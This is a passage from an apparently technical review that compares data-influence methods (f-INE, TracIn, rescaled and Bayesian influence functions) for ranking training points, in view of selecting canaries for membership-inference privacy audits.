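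Panda and colleagues define a training point's influence by how easily someone could tell whether it was in the training set by looking at a chosen measurement, such as the loss on a test point. This is membership inference, an idea they took from privacy auditing. They measure how easy it is by the trade-off between false positives and false negatives, which is a curve rather than a single number. For training that consists of many similar small steps, they prove that this curve approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The distance μ between the two means completely describes that limiting curve, so points can be ranked by μ.

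For a canary and its own loss, μ is almost exactly the quantity an auditor wants. At a 5% false positive rate, μ = 1 corresponds to a true positive rate of 0.26, and μ = 2 to 0.64.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of trainings, so their algorithm, f-INE, estimates it from a single run:

1. After each pass over the data, it takes a random batch that includes the point and another that doesn't.
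2. It computes the dot product of each batch's average gradient with the gradient on the test point. For self-influence, the test point is the training point itself.
3. It subtracts the same quantity for a second model trained alongside, which removes some of the trend over time.
4. At the end, it compares the values from the two kinds of batch and reports the largest μ over all possible thresholds.

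Both models train on the full dataset throughout, so the algorithm tests whether a point's gradient stands out from those of other training points, not whether models trained with and without the point differ. In practice, this makes f-INE much closer to TracIn than to an audit.

The results on mislabelled images fit this description. Panda and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet-18 and ranked the images by self-influence. Over three runs, f-INE found on average about as many of the wrong labels as TracIn. Its recall, the share of wrong labels found, was on average 14.04% better than influence functions' and 10.21% better than TRAK's. On MNIST it was again level with TracIn, and 3.83% ahead of influence functions. Panda and colleagues report training for 100 passes, the point at which Schioppa and colleagues saw that rankings based on the final model had collapsed,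 so the differences may reflect overtraining more than the use of hypothesis tests.

f-INE had a clearer advantage when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on instructions that included 50 with a negative slant on Joe Biden. The top 20% of its ranking contained over 60% of the slanted examples, compared with 44% for a version of TracIn. Its scores also varied less between runs.

Of these newer methods, only f-INE has been tested on ranking mislabelled images by self-influence, a task close to the first step of canary selection. Panda and colleagues did not test it on overlap between training points or use it to choose canaries for an audit.

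### Repairs that keep the final weights

Two other approaches still use only the trained model. Rubinstein and Hopkins' rescaled influence function divides the influence step by 1 minus the removed point's leverage, which gives the exact result for least squares. Kreer and colleagues' Bayesian influence function is the covariance of two points' losses over parameter settings near the trained ones.

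The regression example with points A, B and C shows how much each approach could help. The column for the Bayesian version assumes that the probability of sampling θ is proportional to e^(−L(θ)), where L is the total training loss:

| Point | Influence function | Rescaled step times slope | Loss recomputed after rescaled step | Bayesian version | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
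| B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.59 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.49 | 2.0 |

For the memorized point C, the auditor has to recompute the loss at the shifted parameters, because the slope of C's loss is almost zero and multiplying it by even a correctly rescaled step gives a tiny number. Recomputing the loss takes little computation for one point but requires a separate set of parameters for each candidate.

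If a deep network can fit every training point separately, each point has leverage 1 without damping, and the correction divides by zero. With damping, the result depends heavily on the damping constant, since leverages of 0.99 and 0.999 give corrections of 100 and 1,000. Rubinstein and Hopkins did not test the method on selecting points for an audit.

The Bayesian version still ranks C last, but its score for C is no longer near zero. For squared loss, the score equals the influence function plus half the squared leverage, and this extra term doesn't shrink when the model fits the label. For two points, the extra term is half the squared cross-leverage, so the score can also reveal overlap between memorized points.

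The method also works well for large tables of covariances. The losses on 10,000 candidates at 1,000 parameter settings are enough to compute the covariance of every pair. This takes 10 million loss evaluations and no backward passes beyond those the sampler needs. However, precision is limited. With 1,000 independent samples, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses is typically about ±0.03, which is as large as the weak overlaps in the earlier audit example. The error is larger when samples are taken close together, because they are not independent. Kreer and colleagues did not use their scores to choose canaries.
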